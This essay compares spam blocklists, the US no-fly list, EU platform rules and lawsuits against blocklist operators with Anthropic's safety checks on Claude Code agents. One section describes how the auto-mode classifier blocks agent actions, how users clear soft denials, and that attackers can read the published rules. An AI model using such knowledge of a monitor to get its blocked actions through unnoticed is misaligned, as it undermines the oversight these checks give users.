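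Accounts of what the payment bought differ. In October 2010, the SORBS website still stated that addresses used to send spam would "only" come off the list after a donation. Gilmore (2009), defending SORBS, had written that a donation bought only faster processing, and that nobody could pay to get off the list while the problem continued. Sullivan (2010), the founder of SORBS, explained in *Network Operators Unite Against SORBS* that the rule let SORBS refuse people who it thought were "not playing the game". SORBS had never advertised that others could leave for free, because then everyone would have asked to.

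By that account, a sender who believed the website and paid did worse than one who argued. Senders also couldn't tell from the published rule how SORBS would decide, since the decision actually depended on whether SORBS trusted them.

Lewis and Sergeant reject such payments, even for faster handling. They think charging people to leave a blocklist comes "perilously close" to extortion and damages the reputation of blocklists even when the accusation of extortion is unfair. They recommend that administrators avoid any list that charges. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) highlighted this advice. A charge can discourage frivolous requests, but it also makes a wrongly listed sender pay for the operator's mistake. Operators could avoid this by taking a deposit and refunding it whenever they had been wrong.

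### Spamhaus and the complaint on the RIPE list

Spamhaus does much better than SPEWS or SORBS on most of the six parts. A listed party can look up its address or domain in an online checker, which Spamhaus' *Contact Center* calls "the only path to resolution". Each entry on the Spamhaus Blocklist, a list of known spam sources, has a page about the problem and a link for contacting the removal team. Spamhaus never charges for removal.

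Removal requests for that list have to come from the internet provider in charge of the address, and removals are the "sole decision" of The Spamhaus Project, according to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*. Going through the provider makes some sense, because the provider can confirm that it has disconnected a spammer, while the customer who asks for removal may be the spammer. But Lewis and Sergeant advise most lists against limiting who may ask, and an innocent customer with an unhelpful provider cannot request removal.

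In *Re: botnet controllers*, a July 2020 post to an anti-abuse mailing list run by the European internet registry RIPE, de Joode (2020) complained that Spamhaus acts like a "combined privatised police, court and penal force". He thought its policies hurt lawful businesses such as unmanaged hosting and VPNs. He wanted clear, targeted policies, a quick and transparent complaints procedure, and some form of arbitration to keep personal preferences out of decisions.

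Jordi Palet Martinez, another member, disagreed. Spamhaus had listed addresses he was responsible for a couple of times, and each time he contacted it and got them removed. He argued that if Spamhaus had a dominant position, it had earned it through trust, not a government contract. He also thought that people who interfere with serious criminals may need to stay anonymous to protect their families.

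Trust is a good reason for administrators to use Spamhaus, but it doesn't help a sender whose listing is wrong. Palet Martinez's experience is reassuring but limited, because he ran the networks and could fix the problem himself. The comparison with a penal force is exaggerated, since Spamhaus can't fine or imprison anyone. But De Joode is right that the same organisation writes the criteria, makes the listing and decides whether to remove it. Spamhaus could let an arbitrator settle disputed facts, such as whether an address really sent the spam, while still choosing its own criteria. Staff who fear criminals could give their names only to the arbitrator.

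### Evasion, scale and delay

One good reason for operators to limit procedure is that explanations help abusers. NordSpam's *Policy* withholds the exact listing criteria because they might give spammers hints on avoiding a listing. A spammer who learns why a message failed can change one detail and try again, thousands of times a day. An honest sender has much less use for that detail.

An operator can explain a listing without revealing how to evade it. Lewis and Sergeant want it to disclose the purpose of its criteria, not the exact algorithms, and they let it hide the location of its spam traps, addresses that exist only to catch spam. From a notice such as "This server sent mail on 4 May to people who never signed up", an honest company can learn where to look without learning which address was the trap. Hiding the fact of a listing would protect nothing, since a spammer can look it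 up in the DNS. Even the operator of spambag.org, who refused all mail from listed networks, left his website open to them and writes in his *FAQ* that "everyone is entitled to an explanation".

Operators also argue that they can't hold hearings on this scale. If Spamhaus spent ten minutes reviewing each of the roughly 350,000 addresses it adds to its automated list every day, it would need about 7,300 people working eight-hour days, which rules out a hearing for everyone. But if only one listed party in 1,000 asked for a review, about seven people could do the work.

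The third argument is that delay harms recipients. People can lose money to a fake bank site within hours, so an operator can't leave it open while its owner prepares a defence. This is a strong reason to block first, as long as a quick review follows.

For lists that detect abuse quickly, Lewis and Sergeant favour removal with "no questions asked". A listed party is removed as soon as it asks, and the system lists it again if the abuse continues. The operator can limit repeated requests to stop people from exploiting this. Immediate removal corrects mistakes quickly and prevents many arguments. It suits a hand-maintained list less well, because a released spammer could do a lot of damage before anybody noticed. There, a person should review the request first.

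An operator could therefore handle most requests automatically, give the harder ones to a person within two days, and send the few disputes that remain to someone who had no part in the listing. A wrongly blocked sender might still lose two days of mail, but the operator could protect recipients in the meantime.

### Secrecy on the no-fly list

The US government had a much stronger case for secrecy when it defended its no-fly list. The list keeps people suspected of terrorism off flights, and explaining why someone is on it could expose an informant or a surveillance method. Thirteen US citizens sued after airlines turned them away. One of them, the Marine veteran Ayman Latif, was stuck in Egypt and lost his disability benefits of $899 a month because he couldn't fly home for the required evaluations.

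All thirteen travellers had applied to the government's redress programme, which sent each a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the No Fly List. In *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), usually called *Latif v. Holder*, Judge Anna Brown applied the *Mathews* test. She found that the travellers' interests and the government's were both very strong, so the outcome depended heavily on the risk of error.

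That risk was high because officials needed only a reasonable suspicion to list someone, and travellers who didn't know the reason couldn't correct it. As an earlier court had put it, "Without knowledge of a charge, even simple factual errors may go uncorrected". Going to court barely helped, because the judge would review the same one-sided record. Brown mentioned another traveller, Ibrahim, whom officials had listed in 2004 through human error. They soon took her off the list, but nobody discovered the original mistake until 2013, and she had serious trouble travelling throughout.

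Brown ruled the process unconstitutional. The government had to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and give reasons that would let them respond. To protect secrets, it could write an unclassified summary or show the classified reasons to a lawyer with security clearance. It could withhold both in a particular case, but a court had to be able to review the decision to withhold them.

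In 2015 the US government began telling travellers on its No Fly List that they were listed and which criterion they met, with an unclassified summary when possible, according to the legal database Midpage. A federal appeals court upheld the revised procedure in 2019. But the reasons given could be thin. Judge Raymond Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, described a letter that gave one man no reason beyond "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his travel to Yemen. The government still withholds its full reasons and refuses a live hearing, according to the ACLU, which represented the plaintiffs. In its statement on the ruling (ACLU, 2019), the group added that the four remaining plaintiffs had never been charged with a crime and had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

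If the government can tell a suspected terrorist that he is on the list and roughly why, a company protecting its spam traps can tell a blocked sender at least as much. But such notice can still be inadequate, as the letter about Yemen shows. An operator could give every blocked party a category name and an appeal form and still leave an innocent party with nothing specific to disprove.

### What auto mode tells the user

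Auto mode gives a Claude Code user more procedural protections than most mail lists give a sender. When the classifier blocks an action, a notice usually names the rule that the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration" or "Production Deploy". Users can print the built-in rules and look up the full wording of any of them. Blocked actions are listed in a "Recently denied" tab, where the user can press one key to tell the agent that it may try again.

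The remedy Anthropic recommends depends on the mistake. If the classifier doesn't recognise a company's package registry, the user can add it to the list of trusted destinations. If it keeps blocking a routine command, the user can write a rule that allows the command. If the user did want an unusual action once, they need only say so in the next message and let the agent retry. After several blocks, Claude Code may offer to draft a description of the user's environment.

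For a soft denial, stating the intent is better than appealing, because the user doesn't have to persuade an independent decision-maker. Stating the intent doesn't help with a hard denial.

Some notices give only "Blocked by classifier" as the reason for a denial. Even when a notice names the rule, the name doesn't show which part of a long command triggered it or what the classifier got wrong. If the classifier produces no verdict, Claude Code denies the action without adding it to the "Recently denied" tab. And because a model applies the printed rules, a user can read them all and still not be sure whether an action will be allowed.

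Attackers can also read the rules, a risk that NordSpam wants to avoid and Anthropic evidently accepts. One reason may be that knowing the rules isn't enough to clear a soft denial by request, since the request has to come from the user.

### What a blocked website gets

A website's owner is in a much worse position. In October 2025, Claude Code's domain check gave Shilkov a reply with no reason or contact address, though a refusal might have contained more.

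| | User whose command auto mode blocks | Owner of a site that the domain check blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Can print the built-in rules | Shilkov found the exact rules opaque |
| Notice | Gets a message at once | Has to think of querying the service |
| Reasons | Usually gets the name of a rule | The reply in 2025 had no field for one |
| Chance to answer | Can explain, retry or change a setting | The reply in 2025 named nobody to contact |
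| Decider | The user, for soft denials | Anthropic |
| Remedy | Often takes effect on the next attempt | Depends on reaching Anthropic |

The owner of a blocked site gets less notice than a sender on a mail blocklist, who normally receives an error message. WebFetch checks the domain before it contacts the site, so a refusal leaves nothing in the site's logs. The user sees the refusal but has little reason to tell the owner.

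Anthropic could fix much of this easily. A public page could show whether a domain is blocked, when and broadly why it was blocked, and how to request a review. An automatic email to the site's published contact address would reach some owners who would never think to check the page. Google already does something similar for sites that trigger its malware warnings. Owners registered with its Search Console get a notice and can ask for a review. A criminal learns little from such a notice, since he knows what his site does, but an honest owner may learn from it that his site has been hacked.

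This wouldn't work for auto mode's classifier, which keeps no list of sites and may base a decision on a private conversation that Anthropic can't show to a site's owner. Anthropic could still accept complaints that the classifier keeps misjudging a particular service, and test them with made-up requests.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union requires online platforms to provide several parts of due process. Under Article 17 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes or restricts something a user posted must give that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means and how the user can challenge the decision. Under Article 20, online platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they can't decide those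 complaints using software alone.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body that is independent of the platform. They pay little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. That is a long time for a shop that can't reach its customers, and the decision doesn't bind the platform.

These articles probably don't help a site's owner when an agent check blocks the site. Article 17 protects users of services that store information at their request. Anthropic's domain check doesn't store Shilkov's blog, and he isn't its user. A mail blocklist doesn't store information at a user's request either, so Article 17 doesn't cover it. Articles 20 and 21 cover only platforms that also spread users' content to the public, and they exempt most small companies. The articles might apply to a public directory of tools for agents if it removed a developer's tool.

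Article 17 also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform does not have to explain its decision to a spammer. The exception reflects the same concern that mail operators have about spam. But it depends on the platform classifying the content correctly, and a business mistaken for a spammer needs an explanation as much as anyone.

According to the European Commission, the certified bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this figure doesn't show that half of all moderation decisions are wrong. Some of the reversals were defaults, in which the platform hadn't supplied the content for review. When a platform defended its decision and lost, though, it had seen the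 same post as the outside body and hadn't corrected its mistake.

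## What courts have decided about blocklist operators

A blocked party can sue if the operator does not unblock it. Senders and software companies have done so since 2000, usually bringing several claims at once.

| Claim | What the blocked party has to show | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The operator told others something false and factual about it, which damaged its reputation | The entry is true, or only expresses an opinion |
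| Interference with business | The operator knew of a contract or a likely deal and deliberately and improperly disrupted it | The operator was trying to stop spam and knew of no deal |
| False advertising | The operator made a false or misleading factual claim in advertising or promotion, which influenced buyers and cost the claimant business | The operator wasn't advertising anything |
| Antitrust | An agreement, or the conduct of a firm with market power, harmed competition | One sender's loss leaves the market as competitive as before |

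In defamation cases, American claimants usually have to prove that the statement was false, whereas in England and New Zealand the defendant has to prove that it was true. Courts in all three countries separate fact from opinion by asking whether evidence could disprove the statement, so operators can't turn a factual claim into an opinion by calling it one. For example, "this server relays mail for strangers" is a factual claim, while "we don't care for this server" is an opinion.

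### MAPS and ORBS

MAPS was so sure of its right to publish the RBL that its website had a page called "How to Sue Us". At least three companies sued MAPS in 2000. Yesmail, an email marketer, won a temporary order that kept MAPS from listing it, and the two sides settled within weeks. The polling company Harris Interactive dropped its case. The third was Media3, the web host whose customers included Peacefire.

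In January 2001 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order MAPS to remove Media3 from its blocklist while the case continued. MAPS had called Media3 friendly to spammers, and the judge thought this was probably true because some of Media3's customers sold tools for sending spam. The ruling did not help Media3 customers such as Peacefire. If MAPS accused only the host, and did so accurately, an innocent customer could have its mail blocked even though no one had said anything false about it.

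Alan Brown, who ran ORBS from New Zealand, did worse. ORBS tested mail servers to see whether strangers could send through them, and Brown also listed servers that he was unable to test. Two internet providers, Xtra and Actrix, had blocked his tests. He refused to remove them from the list and they sued. In 2001 a court made him take Xtra off. He closed ORBS that year, sold his own internet company to cover his expenses and had to state that he had listed both providers inappropriately. (A separate award of $42,000 against him concerned insults in a discussion forum, not a listing.)

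Brown maintained that both providers were still relaying spam. But people used ORBS as a list of open servers, and a server that refuses a test isn't necessarily open. A blocklist operator could avoid much of the legal risk by keeping a separate category for servers it couldn't test.

### From $11.7 million to $3

e360 Insight was an email marketing company in Illinois, run by David Linhardt. Spamhaus put it on its list of known spammers, and in 2006 e360 sued for defamation and for interference with both its existing contracts and its future business. Spamhaus, which was based in Britain, had the case moved to federal court and objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it. Then its lawyers withdrew in the middle of a hearing, as CircleID recounted. Judge Charles Kocoras entered a default judgment, which a court can give against a defendant who stops contesting the case.

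That left nobody to challenge Linhardt's sworn estimate of his losses. He claimed $9,250,000 for work he had hoped to win from prospective customers and $2,465,000 for other losses, according to the trial court's later opinion in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*. The judge awarded the full $11,715,000 and barred Spamhaus from listing e360 or Linhardt as a source of spam. The appeals court later lifted the ban, as Leyden reported in *Court junks 11m judgment against Spamhaus*.

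Spamhaus announced that it would ignore the judgment because British courts wouldn't enforce it. e360 then asked the court to order ICANN, the American body that coordinates domain names, to suspend Spamhaus's domain. Kocoras refused, saying that ICANN was independent of Spamhaus and that losing the domain would cut off all of Spamhaus's lawful activities as well as the disputed one.

In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the default. Spamhaus had given up its objection to jurisdiction by raising it, withdrawing it and accepting the default, according to FindLaw's summary of *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007). But the judges threw out the damages, because Linhardt's word alone was not enough to prove them. All e360 had to do now was make a reasonable case for its losses. Instead its figures changed at almost every stage:

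| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Default judgment, 2006 | $11,715,000 |
| e360's estimate before trial | $135,173,577 |
| e360's exhibit at trial | $122,271,346 |
| e360's closing argument | $30,000,000 |
| Trial judge's award, 2010 | $27,002 |
| Final award on appeal, 2011 | $3 |

The Seventh Circuit's *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011) explains how the claim collapsed. Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning, and e360 named 16 new witnesses after its deadline. The trial judge excluded all 16 and gave Linhardt's estimates no weight.

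His method had a basic flaw. Let $n$ be the number of messages that the list stopped, $r$ the average revenue from each message and $c$ the cost that e360 avoided when a message earned nothing. The lost profit is

$$n(r-c)$$

Linhardt's estimate was $nr$, where $n$ was the number of messages he believed had been blocked. Spamhaus probably couldn't have supplied a better number, since other people's mail servers refused the messages and Spamhaus gave the list away without recording who used it.

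The trial judge accepted that e360 had lost three customers, who together had paid it about $27,000 a month. He thought they would probably have stayed for one more month and awarded that sum, plus a dollar for each of the other two claims. But e360 paid royalties whenever its messages earned money, and it gave no evidence of how much. The appeals judges therefore couldn't work out its lost profit and reduced the award to a dollar for each of the three claims.

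Spamhaus called this a victory over a "baseless" judgment in *Spamhaus Victory in Final Appeal in E360 Case*. It did win on damages. But the default judgment had settled liability without any evidence, so the courts never decided whether Spamhaus was right to list e360 or whether American law gave it immunity. Spamhaus had a viable immunity argument that got lost in the procedure, according to *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000* on Eric Goldman's blog.

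e360's case against Spamhaus shows that a large American judgment can be hard to collect from an operator abroad, but that appearing in court and then leaving is dangerous for the operator. It also shows that a blocked party gains very little from winning on liability without records of lost sales. e360 went bankrupt in 2008 and blamed its legal bills, while lawyers worked on Spamhaus's appeals for free.

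### Section 230(c)(2), clause by clause

Spamhaus never got to argue that it was immune under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The best-known part, section 230(c)(1), stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. Section 230(c)(2) protects those who block material. Congress was reacting to a New York ruling against Prodigy, an online service that screened some of its users' messages. The court held that this screening made Prodigy responsible for the messages it missed.

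- *Who it protects.* The immunity covers any "provider or user of an interactive computer service". That includes makers of software that filters, screens, allows or disallows content, provided that they give multiple users access to a server.
- *The good-faith clause, (c)(2)(A).* These providers and users aren't liable for voluntarily restricting access to material, if they act in good faith.
- *What they may restrict.* The material can be anything they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", among other categories. The word "considers" makes their own judgment count, so a court doesn't ask whether it would have objected too.
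- *The tools clause, (c)(2)(B).* They also aren't liable for giving others "the technical means to restrict access" to such material. This clause doesn't mention good faith.

A mail provider that refuses messages would normally rely on the good-faith clause, while the operator of the blocklist it uses would rely on the broader tools clause.

### Zango

Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed its software and accepted advertisements. Kaspersky, which makes security software, classified Zango's programs as adware and blocked them. Zango alleged that users who clicked "Allow" still couldn't install its programs, because Kaspersky's software then showed another warning and denied access.

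In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Kaspersky was immune. Kaspersky counted as a provider of an interactive computer service because its customers' programs fetched new malware definitions from its servers. It had also given people the technical means to block malware, whether or not they could override a particular block. A dissatisfied user could uninstall the software and buy another product.

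The judges left open whether Zango's software was objectionable and whether the tools clause required good faith, because Zango hadn't raised either argument in time. Judge Raymond Fisher, who wrote the no-fly ruling ten years later, agreed with the result but was worried by it. He imagined a browser that quietly removed search results favourable to its maker's competitors. Users who didn't know about the blocking wouldn't switch browsers or complain to the blocked site. He doubted that Congress had meant to protect such blocking.

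### Enigma

A dispute of the kind Fisher had worried about became a lawsuit in 2017. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell security software, and for eight years neither had flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users didn't seem to like. Its software immediately began to flag and quarantine Enigma's two most popular programs. Enigma said the new criteria were a pretext for taking its customers. Malwarebytes said Enigma's programs scared people into believing they needed them.

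The trial judge dismissed the case because of *Zango*. The Ninth Circuit reversed him by two votes to one in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019). The majority held that "otherwise objectionable" doesn't cover software that a provider objects to for anticompetitive reasons. It reasoned that Congress wanted to preserve a competitive market, as the statute says, and that users who pick a security product don't expect it to hide useful things to hurt a rival. But the majority declined to confine the phrase to sexual or violent material, and thought spam and malware could qualify. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the statute contains no exception for competitors and that only Congress could add one. Her argument about the wording is stronger, though the majority's reading makes more sense of the law's stated aims.

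The case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2023, this time over false advertising. The trial judge had treated all of Malwarebytes's labels as opinions. The appeals court decided that a security company makes a factual claim when it calls a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat". It still treated "potentially unwanted program" as an opinion (Tushnet, 2023, *The fact/opinion divide*). The dissenting judge thought the decision sent "a chilling message" to companies that classify malware, according to *9th Circ. Revives Lanham Act Suit As Dissent Raises Red Flag* (Eslinger, 2023).

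A warning inside a product is not obviously an advertisement. But Malwarebytes showed the labels during a free trial, beside a button marked "Upgrade Now", and in June 2024 the trial judge held that this could count as advertising. Enigma also said it had received hundreds of complaints, some from people who thought its programs were malware, as Tushnet (2024) recounts in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*

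All these rulings came before a trial, when judges assume that the claimant's allegations are true. The rulings let Enigma try to prove its case. The judges did not find that Malwarebytes had acted to hurt a competitor, and they awarded no money.

### Gmail's spam folder

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail sent its emails to spam folders for a short period each month. Google relied on section 230, but the trial court refused to apply it at that stage. The tools clause didn't apply because, on the RNC's account, Google was making the filtering decisions itself, not just giving users the means to filter. The good-faith clause didn't end the case either, because the RNC had alleged bad faith.

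In January, the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) upheld the dismissal of the RNC's suit over Gmail's spam filter. An email service isn't a "common carrier" that must take everyone's business, as an airline must, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). Goldman, who thinks the trial court was wrong about section 230 immunity, notes in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026) that the RNC lost because it hadn't made out the basic elements of its claims. An operator can therefore win a case even if its immunity argument fails.

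Section 230 also protects filter providers when their filters let too much through, according to a federal court in Connecticut that used it in February 2026 to bar a suit over unwanted spam in Gmail. Goldman (2026) argues in *Section 230 Preempts Lawsuit Over Unwanted Gmail Spam* that nobody could offer a filter if providers were liable for what it missed.

### Routes in Europe

European law has no general counterpart to section 230(c)(2), so an operator usually has to defend the listing on its merits. In 2014 two Californian email marketers, Craig Ames and Rob McGee, sued Spamhaus for libel in London for naming them in its register of known spam operations. A judgment there would have been easy to enforce, unlike one from the court where e360 sued. The High Court refused to dismiss the case early, but they later dropped it and paid Spamhaus's costs, so the court never ruled on whether the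 entry was true.

German law protects an established business against direct interference. This suits a blocked company better than a defamation claim does, because the company needn't show that anyone made a false statement. In 2007 the regional court in Lüneburg applied this protection against a provider that had blocked another company's entire mail server when it could have blocked only the address sending the unwanted mail. The court considered whether the block went further than necessary, as Peacefire would have wanted a court to do with MAPS.

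Data protection law may apply to list operators more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a bank drew strongly on it, even though the bank decided whether to lend.

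This is a serious problem for operators who say that only the adopter decides. A freelancer whose mail bounces because of an automated listing could argue that the listing was the decision. She could demand that a person review it, or argue that the operator had no right to automate it at all. But the regulation protects only people, not companies, and even a freelancer would have to show that losing mail affected her about as seriously as a refused loan. The argument appears to be untested, and a court might treat a blocklist differently from a credit score.

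The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 is less useful. It requires online marketplaces, app stores and similar services to give a business reasons when they restrict it, and most of them must also have a complaints system. However, it applies only to services that have a contract with the business and help it reach consumers. Spamhaus has no contract with the senders it lists, and Anthropic has none with the sites its domain check blocks. A developer whose tool disappeared from a marketplace for agents would have a better case, if the marketplace served consumers. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.)

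### Suing over an agent's refusal

If Claude Code's domain check wrongly blocked a website that sells software tools, the owner might sue Anthropic in California. Courts don't appear to have ruled on a case like this, in which the owner wants to let agents in. The litigation between Amazon and Perplexity concerned a site whose owner wanted to keep an agent out.

To win a defamation claim, a site's owner needs a false statement of fact. A reply with `can_fetch` set to false means only that the agent may not load the page. If the operator's reply labeled the site "malicious", the 2023 *Enigma* ruling would help the owner, although that ruling was about false advertising. This gives operators an incentive to withhold the specific reasons that a fair procedure requires, because those reasons give the owner something to sue over.

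To win a claim for interference with business, the owner of a blocked site has to identify contracts or likely sales, and show that Anthropic knew of them and meant to disrupt them. A blog with anonymous readers would probably fail. A company that sells data to named customers, and whose customers' agents fetch that data every day, might succeed if it told Anthropic about the contracts and Anthropic kept the block without good reason.

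False advertising and antitrust claims best suit a site owner who competes with Anthropic. Even a competitor might struggle to call a refused fetch an advertisement, because it doesn't normally appear beside an upgrade button. For an antitrust claim, the owner would have to show that Anthropic had market power or had agreed with others to exclude the site, and that competition suffered. A block on a rival's website doesn't prove an anticompetitive motive, since WebFetch once refused deepseek.com only because it couldn't complete its check.

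If one of these claims survived, Anthropic would probably plead immunity under the tools clause. Its argument would have five premises:

1. It provides an interactive computer service.
2. A website is "material".
3. It considered this website objectionable.
4. It only gave users the technical means to block the site.
5. It had no anticompetitive reason for the block.

*Zango* strongly supports the claim that Anthropic provides an interactive computer service, because many users' machines query its server. A website is also plainly "material" under section 230(c)(2), but an agent's command may not be. This matters for auto mode because the classifier restricts an action when it stops an agent from deleting a database or placing an order, while the statute refers to restricting access to material. A court could stretch "material" to cover a command, but that would go beyond *Zango* and *Enigma*,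 which were both about blocked software.

Anthropic could easily show that it considered the site objectionable if it had listed the site as dangerous. If WebFetch refused the page because the server was down, Anthropic would have made no judgment about the site, so the immunity might not apply. The site's owner would also find it hard, though, to prove that Anthropic intended any harm.

The hardest question is whether Anthropic "only gave users the means." Like Kaspersky's product, WebFetch runs on the user's machine and uses information from the company's server. Users can also switch the check off. But, as with Gmail, the company decides what to block, and many users never chose the check or even knew about it. If a court followed the Gmail ruling, Anthropic would have to rely on the good-faith clause instead. Goldman's *Large Roundup of Section 230 Rulings* describes a case in which a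 court held that an owner can't defeat that clause just by asserting bad faith. The owner would need specific facts, such as that Anthropic ignored a complaint backed by evidence.

The last premise depends on what the site's owner sells. *Enigma* could let the suit continue if the owner sells a rival coding agent and has some evidence of motive, but it wouldn't help an owner who sells handmade furniture.

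The site's owner might find it easier to prove its loss than e360 did. The site's own records don't include the refused visits, but Anthropic's logs might, and the owner could ask a court to order Anthropic to hand over those logs. The owner would still have to show how many of the visits would have led to a sale.

A user might have the opposite complaint, that auto mode let an agent destroy her files. The Connecticut ruling about missed spam may not protect Anthropic here, because strangers sent the spam, whereas Anthropic's own model wrote the command. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains that it is still an open question whether section 230 covers generative AI output. Her contract with Anthropic might matter more than section 230.

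### Whether operators should be immune

Operators need some protection, because even a hopeless suit is expensive to defend. Spamhaus spent about five years in court against a company that could prove almost no loss. At its present rate, Spamhaus adds roughly 128 million entries a year to its automated list. If one entry in a million led to a lawsuit, it would face about 128 suits a year. A small operator without free lawyers would probably remove anyone who threatened to sue from its list, so spammers would soon learn to make such threats.

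In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, Goldman predicts that security companies will stop classifying one another's products as threats, even when they are threats. The *Enigma* exception could then protect a dishonest program that calls itself security software, because anyone who blocks it may be a competitor. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported Google against the RNC, argues that courts aren't equipped to second-guess spam filters that change constantly.

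Section 230 also saves operators less money than it might. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. If a trial judge rejects an operator's section 230 defence, the operator must therefore usually wait until the case ends to appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services without Meta's money will have to pay to defend suits they should eventually win. EPIC, a privacy group, makes the counterargument that separate appeals at every stage also make cases longer and more expensive.

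The argument against broad immunity is that a blocked party often has no recourse except the courts if the operator won't reconsider. Unlike an appeal form, a court can order the operator to produce its records and explain itself under oath, but early dismissal under section 230 ends the case before that happens. The court in *Zango* relied on users to punish bad blocking by switching products, but Fisher pointed out that users can't do this if they don't know about the blocking.

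Some judges want to narrow section 230 more generally. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that his court had read the statute so broadly that it had become an all-purpose shield for internet platforms. He can be right about that even if Goldman is also right that judges have added exceptions Congress didn't write, as in *Enigma*, which makes immunity depend on a motive that isn't in the statute.

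Motive is also an awkward test, because a rival can allege a bad one fairly easily, while a small blog blocked through carelessness has none to allege. A better test might be how the operator responds to evidence of a mistake. Congress could keep the immunity for every initial block but withdraw it from an operator that receives specific evidence of an error and keeps the entry without investigating. Spammers would send false evidence in bulk, so the law would have to let operators reject it quickly. But the owner of a wrongly blocked blog could then get a hearing even if they weren't a competitor.

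## Capture and conflicts of interest

It is much harder to show that a bad motive changed an operator's decision than to allege the motive, because most operators gain from some of their decisions, and those decisions may still be correct.

An operator has a *conflict of interest* when it would benefit from deciding one way. *Capture* occurs when a service's rules or decisions are steered towards the interests of a funder, competitor, state or faction. A conflict can exist before the operator decides anything, but capture requires a rule or decision that would have been different if the interest had not existed.

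Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars accuse government regulators of capture too readily. They want the accuser to show what the public interest required, how the policy departed from it in an industry's favour, and what the industry did to bring that about. A private blocklist has no general duty to the public, but it usually has a stated purpose, such as keeping spam out of mailboxes, and an accuser can judge its decisions against that purpose.

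### Holding the merits fixed

A bad block can also come from honest disagreement, error or mission drift. MIT and ORBS disagreed about whether open mail servers belonged on a list, and neither needed an ulterior motive to hold its view. Google's stray slash in 2009 was an error that affected Google's own pages as well as its competitors'. In *mission drift*, an operator takes on new purposes without an outsider steering it. MAPS did this when it went from listing sources of spam to pressuring Peacefire's host.

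To distinguish capture from these, an outsider can compare cases that are equally strong under the operator's published rules but affect its interests differently. Let $M$ be the merits of a case, and let $I$ be 1 if the operator or its backer would gain from a block and 0 if not. An operator that follows its rules should satisfy

$$P(\text{block}\mid M, I=1)=P(\text{block}\mid M, I=0)$$

Suppose a researcher collects 50 pairs of websites, each matching a site owned by a rival of the operator with an unrelated site that has similar content and a similar security record. The service treats both sites alike in 38 pairs. In the other 12, it blocks only the rival's site 11 times and only the unrelated site once. If rivalry made no difference, each of those 12 pairs would be a coin toss, and a result at least this unfavourable to rivals would occur with probability 13/4096, or about 0.3%. The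 test depends on good matching, since the rivals' sites may share a real fault that the researcher missed.

Undisclosed payments are also evidence of capture, because adopters can't account for an influence they don't know about. Unevenly applied rules are evidence too. If two companies did the same thing and the operator blocked only one, even that single example can be persuasive unless the operator can point to a relevant difference between them.

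### Acceptable Ads

The German company eyeo makes Adblock Plus, a browser extension that hides adverts. In 2011 it began letting some adverts through by default, under a programme called Acceptable Ads. Adverts must meet criteria for placement, size and labelling. Most participants pay nothing, but a company that gains more than 10 million advert views a month from the programme normally pays eyeo 30% of the extra revenue. The Financial Times reported in 2015 that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among those paying.

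Eyeo therefore gives up revenue whenever it refuses a large advertiser. The German publisher Axel Springer sued, and in 2016 an appeals court in Cologne held that the paid exemptions were an unlawful aggressive practice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2018. It found the business model lawful, but that does not settle whether eyeo had ever let in an advert because of the fee.

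Walls, Kilmer and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements*, studied the list of exemptions. It had grown from 9 filters in 2011 to more than 5,900 in the spring of 2015, and it allowed adverts on 2.6 million parked domains, which are registered addresses with no real website. It's hard to see what readers gain from these adverts, but eyeo's criteria concern how an advert looks, so an honest reviewer could have approved them.

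A better test would be to submit the same advert on behalf of companies that pay and companies that don't. Without that test, Acceptable Ads is evidence of a serious conflict of interest but not of a captured decision. Eyeo has reduced the conflict somewhat. It publishes the fee, users can turn the exemptions off, and since 2017 a separate committee has set the criteria, although eyeo still applies them.

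### Piracy Shield

Piracy Shield is a blocking system that Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, has run since February 2024. Rights holders enter the addresses they believe carry pirated football matches, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. No judge reviews a request first. The speed is reasonable, since a live match is worth little to its broadcaster once it's over. But Serie A, Italy's top football league and one of the system's main beneficiaries, donated the software.

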